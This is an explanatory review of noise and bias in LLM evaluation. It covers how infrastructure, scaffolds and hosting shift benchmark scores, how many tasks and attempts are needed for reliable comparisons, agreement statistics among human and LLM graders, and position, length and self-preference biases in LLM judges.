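Repeated runs on the same equipment show only part of the variation, because another team may run the same test differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six settings, ranging from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a larger gap than often separates the leading models on public rankings.

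Under the strict resource limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when the agent briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. With three times the recommended resources, such errors fell to 2.1%. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway, so the score rose by only about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

Above three times the recommended amount, extra resources did more than prevent crashes. Infrastructure errors fell by a further 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the rise, so the rest must have come from attempts that would previously have finished and failed. The agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. In one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a large collection of data-analysis software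 and, under a tight limit, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Raising the limit therefore changes the test from one that rewards economical methods to one that also rewards making good use of plentiful resources.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. It also advises scepticism about differences under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Its staff have noticed that scores change with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when demand is high, but they haven't measured this.

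A laboratory that always uses the same well-resourced servers will get the same advantage in every run, so rerunning the test will not reveal it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reviewed other sources of variation in January 2026. It compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found that they gave the model different instructions and used different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain much of this range, because the standard error with 198 questions is about 3 points, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by a similar amount.

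The scaffold made a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Bjarnason and colleagues found a more extreme case. On a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. On the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 points to half a point, which the researchers could not have discovered by rerunning the test on either scaffold alone.

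The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that some returned empty or incomplete answers, refused requests when they were busy, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts, did not send one of them the correct setting for how much a model should reason, so all three levels gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it would not normally do in its published scores, so the experiment shows how much they can lower a score if an evaluator doesn't notice them. New models, which people most want tested quickly, had more of these problems than established ones.

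In the *AgentLens* study, Kimi K2.6 came last with a quality score of 28.1. Podivilov and colleagues attribute much of the low score to a fault at OpenRouter, which garbled the model's instructions to its tools. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 when the researchers hosted it themselves and 60.6 through OpenRouter. It passed more of the automated checks through OpenRouter, but the LLM judges' lower scores brought its overall score down.

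### How many tasks and attempts are enough

Suppose an agent scores 35% on 500 tasks, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Miller divides the variance of such a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts/K)/n

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. The total for one run follows from the formula for pass-or-fail grades: 0.35 × 0.65/500, or 4.55 when measured in squared percentage points. Its square root is a standard error of 2.1 points. Variation between runs contributes 1.5², or 2.25. The remaining 2.30 comes from having these particular 500 tasks and no others.

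Ten runs reduce the first part from 2.25 to 0.225 and leave the second part unchanged. The total is then 2.53, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. An unlimited number of runs would only reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. The team could get the same precision as ten runs with about 900 attempts instead of 5,000 by attempting a different task each time.

A team that treated those 5,000 attempts as 5,000 independent tasks would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points, less than half the correct figure. Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The formula that assumes independent questions gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but one that allowed for groups of questions about the same passage gave 1.34. This problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument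 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Reruns are more useful if the team cares only about accuracy on those 500 tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The standard error is then 1.5 points for one run and 0.5 for ten. Bjarnason and colleagues base their recommendations on this measure. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but that agent might not be better on other tasks.

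Comparing two systems is harder than measuring one, because both scores contain noise. Suppose two models score near 50% and one is truly 3 points better. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equally good models. If each model gets its own separate set of tasks, the number required for each is

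(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25)/0.03² ≈ 4,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and each 0.25 is the variance of a pass-or-fail grade when the pass rate is 50%. Few benchmarks are this large.

The team can do better by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. Suppose the shop tries two prompts on the same 200 questions. Both prompts produce good answers to 150 questions and bad answers to 24. Only the old prompt succeeds on 10, and only the new one succeeds on 16, so the new prompt is ahead by six questions, or 3 points. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, because the 174 questions on which the prompts agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty. With two separate sets of questions, it would have been 3.9 points. The shop still can't be confident that the new prompt is better, but it has a more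 precise estimate of the difference without asking more questions.

The size of this saving depends on how similar the tasks' difficulty is for the two models. The table shows how many tasks are needed to detect the 3-point gap if each model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Tasks for each model |
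|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one attempt at each | 4,400 |
| Separate tasks, ten attempts at each | 1,700 |
| Same tasks, one attempt at each | 3,600 |
| Same tasks, ten attempts at each | 1,000 |

Testing the models on the same tasks helps only modestly when each model attempts each task once, because luck in individual attempts obscures much of the similarity between the models. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, and the shared tasks then cancel much of the remaining variation. With a correlation of 0.8, which is more realistic for two versions of the same chatbot, about 580 tasks would be enough with ten attempts at each.

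Miller gives a figure of 969 tasks for a similar case with no variation between attempts. That figure contains an arithmetic error, and the paper's own assumptions lead to about 730.

The ten-attempt designs need fewer tasks but more computation. A thousand tasks with ten attempts each require 10,000 attempts per model, compared with 3,600 for the one-attempt design. A team that can easily write or collect new tasks should usually do that first, while a team with a fixed benchmark may have to rerun the tasks it has. For the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, under the table's assumptions, the smallest reliably detectable gap between two models is 12.9 points with one attempt per question and 6.8 with ten.

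All these figures assume that the team makes only one comparison, chosen in advance. If it makes 20 separate comparisons between equally good systems, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that runs every comparison between a group of models and adjusts for the number of comparisons, which prevents a user from counting only the successful ones. Under one of its methods, the strongest of 20 results must meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes nearly twice as many tasks.

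## Disagreement among human and model graders

The shop's score can change even if the chatbot's answers don't, because the grading can vary too. An LLM judge may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. Two members of the support staff may disagree about it. One person may also grade the first answer and the fiftieth by different standards, having learned what to look for. Repeating the grading will average out random changes in a judge's verdicts, but it won't settle a dispute between two people who want different things from the chatbot.

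### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, but this can make poor agreement look good. Suppose two members of staff each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 82 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 2 |

Two people who each passed 90% of the answers at random, without reading them, would both pass 81% and both fail 1%. They would therefore agree 82% of the time, which is almost as often as the staff do. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

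κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. It is so low because each grader failed ten answers, but only two of those were the same. If the team wants a list of bad answers to fix, the list will depend almost entirely on who did the reading. If each grader had instead passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68.

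Kappa depends on the answers as well as on the graders. Suppose two graders each make independent mistakes on about 9% of answers, whether the answers are good or bad. They will agree 84% of the time regardless of how many answers are good, but their kappa will be 0.68 if half are good and 0.43 if 90% are. Kappa may therefore fall when a team improves its chatbot, even if the graders are as careful as before. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against the similar mistake of treating a reliability figure as a property of the judge alone when it also depends on the samples scored.

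Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, to incomplete sets of grades and to ordered scales:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average distance between the grades that different graders gave to the same answer. D_e is the average distance expected if the same grades were assigned at random. For pass-or-fail grades, the distance is 0 or 1, and alpha for the two members of staff is 1 − 0.16/0.18, which is again 0.11. For grades on a scale, alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. With squared distances, for example, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 1, and a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts as 4.

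In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and gave the same grade on only 55.8% of them. Alpha was still 0.687 because many of the splits were between 1 and 2, which alpha treats as smaller disagreements than splits between 0 and 2. Fleiss' kappa, which handles several graders but counts every disagreement equally, was lower. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

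### LLM judges grading the same answer again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models grade the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. One of their tests was MT-Bench, in which the judge picks the better of two chatbots' replies to the same user or declares a tie. Alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

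In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a pair matched its most common verdict on that pair. Two verdicts on the same pair match less often. If 86% of verdicts favour one answer and the rest favour the other, two drawn at random will agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

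The instability was concentrated in about half of the pairs. On 14 pairs, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so judges should be steadier when one answer is clearly better. The study also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some of the changes may have come from the order rather than chance.

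The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%, kappa 0.51). Taking a majority over 50 trials removes most of the randomness, so the disagreement mainly reflects consistent differences between the models, and running more trials would not resolve it. With only 29 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 60% to 91%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found much more consistent judges in *Reliability without Validity*, with an average self-agreement of 0.943 on MT-Bench. They ran their judges at temperature 0, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, and temperature explains at least part of the gap. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, the share of verdicts matching the majority rose from 86% to about 95%. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little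 as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Differences between the models probably contributed too.

Whether graders chose between two answers or gave a score does not explain the gap, because the low figures on MT-Bench also came from choices between two answers, and scores can be very stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%.

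These stable scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 and 0.340, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the responses an average of 23 points higher than people did.

A judge that is stable with one prompt may give different verdicts with another. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested their judges on SummaC, which asks whether a summary contradicts the article it is based on. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower when they turned random sampling off. They conclude that doing so hurts performance, but the difference was no larger than the usual spread between runs.

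### Agreement among people

Human graders often disagree about open-ended work. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If chance agreement was about 50%, the experts' kappa would be 0.42.

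More training does not always resolve disagreement among graders. The expert raters in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) graded conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of practice to align their standards, their kappa was still 0.45 to 0.64, and an LLM judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Academic peer reviewers agreed less in *PRAIB* (2026), where alpha for their ratings of conference papers was in the range that researchers conventionally call slight to fair.

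How much people agree depends heavily on which quality they are grading. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support written by language models. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Haldar and Hockenmaier found a similar pattern in SummEval, a collection of graded news summaries. Alpha among experts was 0.798 for whether a summary was factually consistent with the article but 0.398 for whether it included the relevant points. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers was very low, with an alpha of at most 0.247.

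Some published figures make agreement look better than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers. At least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was 0.34. The researchers thought alpha was too sensitive to a single differing response, but agreement between two people out of three is also an easy standard to meet. If each question had four options and all three experts guessed at random, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time.

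Tiwari's nine annotators, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly. The correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. Tiwari also gives a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine annotators' scores, which implies about 0.965 for a single annotator. An average can be reliable even when individual graders disagree a lot. If a single grader's reliability were 0.5, the average of nine would still have a reliability of 0.9.

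The annotators may have agreed so well because the responses were easy to judge. They came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half were no more than 77 characters long. Many were probably plainly wrong. Tiwari does not describe who the annotators were or how they prepared, so a shared background or detailed training could also have helped. Either way, a team comparing two competent reports shouldn't expect its graders to agree this well.

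All these figures compare different people. To judge whether an LLM is unusually inconsistent with itself, researchers would also need people to grade the same answer twice, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such data in the benchmarks they used. On MT-Bench, alpha between different people was 0.478, although individuals matched the majority verdict 82.7% of the time, which looks like much stronger agreement.

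### Standards that change during grading

For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build an evaluation of a model that picked out well-known people, organisations and other named things from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to see outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in the criteria "criteria drift".

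Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and was no longer sure whether the rule against hashtags should forbid this. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one person twice failed an output that seemed acceptable.

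Drift in grading standards can bias a comparison. Suppose the shop's staff grade the old chatbot's answers in the morning and the new chatbot's in the afternoon, and become more lenient as the day goes on. The new chatbot will score higher even if it is no better. Mixing the two sets of answers in random order prevents this, although it does not make the standard steadier. The staff can also use a first batch to settle their criteria and then grade all the answers by those criteria, including the first batch again.

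Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, because participants adapted them to the model's outputs, which will change with a new model or prompt. They may be right, but each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, which is too short to show what happens over weeks of grading. It is also unclear whether the later criteria are better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that subject experts also changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of whether they had learned something general or had only reacted to those examples. A team could find out by applying both sets of criteria, old and new, to fresh outputs and checking which better predicts what its customers do.

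### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat, and it replies, "You have 30 days from delivery." One of the staff grading the answer fails it because he misremembers the limit as 14 days. He will change his verdict when he checks the policy.

Two of his colleagues know the policy and still disagree about whether the answer is helpful. The shop counts an answer as helpful if it is right and the customer could act on it without asking again. One colleague passes the answer because the customer asked for a deadline and got one, while the other fails it because the customer will have to write back to find out where to send the coat. Neither has misread anything. The definition does not specify whether "act on it" means knowing the deadline or being able to complete the return, so reading it more carefully won't settle the disagreement.

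A single grader may consider more than one verdict reasonable when they lack context or when the definition of the property they are grading is incomplete. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most grading forms accept only one verdict, even when the grader considers several reasonable.

Suppose many people grade the answer about the coat. Half think only a fail is reasonable, 20% think only a pass is reasonable, and 30% could accept either. If they have to choose, and the undecided people split evenly, 35% will pass the answer and 65% will fail it. The result would be the same if nobody were undecided and 35% insisted on a pass. But a shop that uses any answer at least half of its graders could pass would use this one in the first case, where 50% could pass it, and reject it in the second,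 where only 35% could. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying opinions from such forced choices alone, unless the instructions tell graders what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable.

LLM judges resolve undecided cases differently from people and from one another, which affects which judge a team picks. In one test on toxic comments, the usual method, which compares judges with human raters who must choose one verdict, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the comparison allowed for several reasonable verdicts. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected by the alternative method.

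That figure depends on an assumption about how often human graders are undecided. The existing data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues did not know which verdicts the graders would have considered reasonable. They simulated different levels of indecision, using the range they observed in the models. If people are undecided less often than that, the loss from the usual method will be smaller.

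### Rubrics, adjudication and majority votes

A detailed rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. The shop could ask whether the answer gives the correct deadline and, separately, whether it explains how to return the coat. The two colleagues would agree on both points, and the shop could then decide whether explaining how to return the coat should count.

Agreement on narrow points can be very high. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, people agreed on 99.8% of verdicts about individual criteria, and an LLM judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.911). Both rates are far higher than the 71% agreement among experts in *GDPval*, though the tasks differ and *GDPval* asked for an overall comparison. *MKA* also limited this check to criteria about facts, quantities and structure, so the results do not cover harder questions, such as whether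 a report is persuasive or gives good advice.

A shared rubric also hides graders' disagreement about what it should contain. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics before scoring answers. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two experts' rubrics typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of pairs of expert scores were within ten percentage points of each other. A shared rubric would probably have brought the scores closer together, but only because its author would have decided what mattered for all the experts.

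Graders can agree perfectly while using a bad rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes how to look for faults in a rubric by comparing many attempts at the same task. A criterion is unfair if it fails attempts that do what the task required. A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers, as when one calculates a value with a formula and another enters a constant. A criterion that every attempt passes does not help to compare them, but it may still be needed to catch a serious fault in future attempts.

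Adjudication means reviewing the evidence after graders disagree and settling on a verdict. It works well for mistakes like the one about the 14-day limit, because somebody can look up the policy. *RubricCraft* uses a similar review to decide whether a failed criterion shows a fault in the attempt or in the criterion itself. But adjudication can also conceal a choice between reasonable interpretations. In SummEval, the experts' kappa rose from 0.413 in their first round of grading to 0.713 in their second. They may have corrected mistakes or learned to apply the same interpretation, and the higher kappa doesn't show which. If an adjudicator decides that the answer about the coat should pass, the shop ought to add the reason to its definition of "helpful" so that the next two graders don't have the same disagreement.

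Majority votes are most useful against random variation. In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority of three verdicts matched the judge's 50-trial majority about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts. Yagubyan counts verdicts that differ from the 50-trial majority as incorrect, but that majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict and can be wrong.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that majority voting only slightly improved agreement with human labels on SummaC. Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from 79.4% for a single run to 80.6% for the majority of three. If its errors on different runs had been independent, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time, so most of the errors must have recurred from run to run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which tested juries of LLM judges, also concludes that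 adding votes does little when the judges' errors are correlated.

A majority vote among human graders also hides how divided they were. The answer about the coat would get the label "fail", just like an answer that every grader failed. Combining people's scores can also distort comparisons with an LLM judge. *What Users Cannot See* compared its judges with the average of two experts' scores, and warns that a judge can agree with this average more than the experts agree with each other without being a better grader. The average is a steadier target because it smooths out each expert's quirks.

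Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If that is too much work for the whole set, a team can do it for a sample. In the researchers' simulations, 100 items graded both this way and by forced choice were enough to correct most of the problem. If only forced choices are available, they advise comparing the model judge with the full split of human votes, which is possible only if the team has kept each person's verdict.

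## Systematic bias in LLM judges

A judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs, but its verdicts would not show which answer was better. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. When they repeated its comparisons on MT-Bench, alpha between the runs was 0.992, the highest in the study, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts.

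The study covers 21 judges from nine companies and about 541,000 verdicts. It uses three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people chose the reply they preferred; 350 from JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer. These are some of the judges that took all the tests:

| Judge | Alpha between repeated runs (MT-Bench) | Verdicts that change with the order (MT-Bench) | Verdicts that change with the order (JudgeBench) | Reported position bias (MT-Bench) |
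|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |

The last column is inconsistent with the others. The paper defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to one position, so 0.192 should mean that Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. Only pairs whose verdict changes when the order is reversed can cause this imbalance, so at least 38% of pairs would have to change. The paper reports half that percentage. It may have omitted a division by two when calculating bias, which would not affect the ranking of the judges, but the share of changed verdicts is the safer measure.

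A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues used a single English prompt and switched off or limited the judges' reasoning, so the judges might behave differently in ordinary use.

A judge's explanations do not protect against this kind of error. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences and written reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then tested 12 judges on them. The judges could give reasons consistent with their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

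### Why kappa was so much lower than agreement

The main finding of the 21-judge study is a gap between how often judges agree with people and their kappa, which subtracts chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, at 34 points, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement.

If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 84.9% agreement gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of (0.849 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

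Ties probably explain the rest of the gap. The 84.9% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement among the three possible verdicts is about one-third, as the paper states, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67.4% agreement. Norman and colleagues do not report this figure, but it is close to the 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found with ties included. Without ties, that agreement was 85%. On this reading, about 15 points of the gap are a correction for chance, and the other 19 arise because the two figures cover different comparisons. RewardBench has no ties, and the simple calculation almost works there. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement implies a kappa of 0.91, and Norman and colleagues report 0.898.

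LLM judges match people poorly on ties, partly because they seldom declare one. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.70 is the fairer summary if a team only needs to know which of two clearly different answers is better, and 0.511 is the fairer one if it also needs to know when two versions are equally good.

### Position

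Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A team can test for it without human labels by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks a different winner each time, it must be wrong at least once.

Suppose the shop compares its old and new chatbots on 200 questions and always puts the new one's answer first. If the two are equally good, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 38 of the pairs (19%), the new chatbot will win 119 to 81. Putting the answers in random order removes the advantage on average, although luck still decides those 38 pairs. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter method. They had the judge compare every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

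In 2023, LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Small models still did badly two years later. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

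The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are low partly because MT-Bench is an easier test, as it compares answers from different models, which are less alike. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs that were much more alike. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at similar lengths, and four judges chose between the summaries. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

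The layout also affected which position the judges favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's position bias measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for others.

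A judge's measured bias on one task may not hold for other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's reported bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041, but *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 pairs of news summaries on which the same model showed position bias. The model favoured the second summary in 794 of these pairs and the first in one.

Grading one answer at a time doesn't entirely avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores or its criteria can affect the result. As with comparisons between answers, the remedy is to vary the order and combine the verdicts.

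Zarei and colleagues found that letting a judge declare a tie, with no other change, increased disagreement between its verdicts when the two answers were shown in opposite orders. This happened in six of eight settings, often because a judge chose a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. The researchers got better results by having the judge grade four qualities separately, write an analysis before each verdict, and then choose a winner or a tie. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with grading the four qualities without the analysis or the tie option. Much of the improvement came from judges declaring ties instead of choosing winners. They declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%.

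### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to rate longer answers more highly than their quality deserves. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a list and inserting a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The largest correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict was 0.010. However, the calculation does not control for answer quality, which weakens this evidence. If longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, a fair judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge undervalues long answers.

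The result for summaries was very different. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge chose a winner, and the average difference in length was 13 or 14 words. They then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. The typical difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original wins may have been deserved, since 14 more words can hold another fact, and nobody asked people which summaries were better.

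Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 judges with human verdicts on the same pairs and found that ten chose the longer answer more often than people did. The human comparison makes this the most direct of the three tests. Its result shows that the near-zero correlations on MT-Bench are a poor reason to stop checking for length bias, though it doesn't contradict them, since they came from different answers and mostly different judges.

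### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or a closely related model. It is harder to measure than the other two biases because the judge's own answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to determine whether this was self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality by subtracting a reference grade from the judge's grade for its own answer.

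Even with a correct reference, a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate this from self-preference by replacing the judge's answer with another model's. They take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer. They then substitute a third model's answer that also lost to the rival, and ask again:

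self-preference = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

A judge's self-preference can be measured by subtracting the chance of winning it gives other models' wrong answers from the chance it gives its own wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance, 4.7 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own a 54.1% chance, 20 points higher than it gave other models', but it had only 20 wrong answers to test. Across 37,448 comparisons, the subtraction removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

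That 90% can still distort a ranking. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, ten of them in common, and one of the models is also the judge. Suppose too that the judge misses every error on questions it got wrong itself and catches all the others. It will miss all 20 of its own errors but only ten of the other model's, so it will score itself 100 and the other model 90, when both should score 80. Roytburg and colleagues' method would find no self-preference, because the judge treats both models' wrong answers to the ten shared questions alike.

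Newer studies disagree about how much true self-preference there is. Mikhailov and colleagues examined 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers more than people and unrelated judges did, especially when grading naturalness or overall quality. Zarei and colleagues, who used GPT-OSS-120b both to write and to judge summaries, found no overall self-preference.

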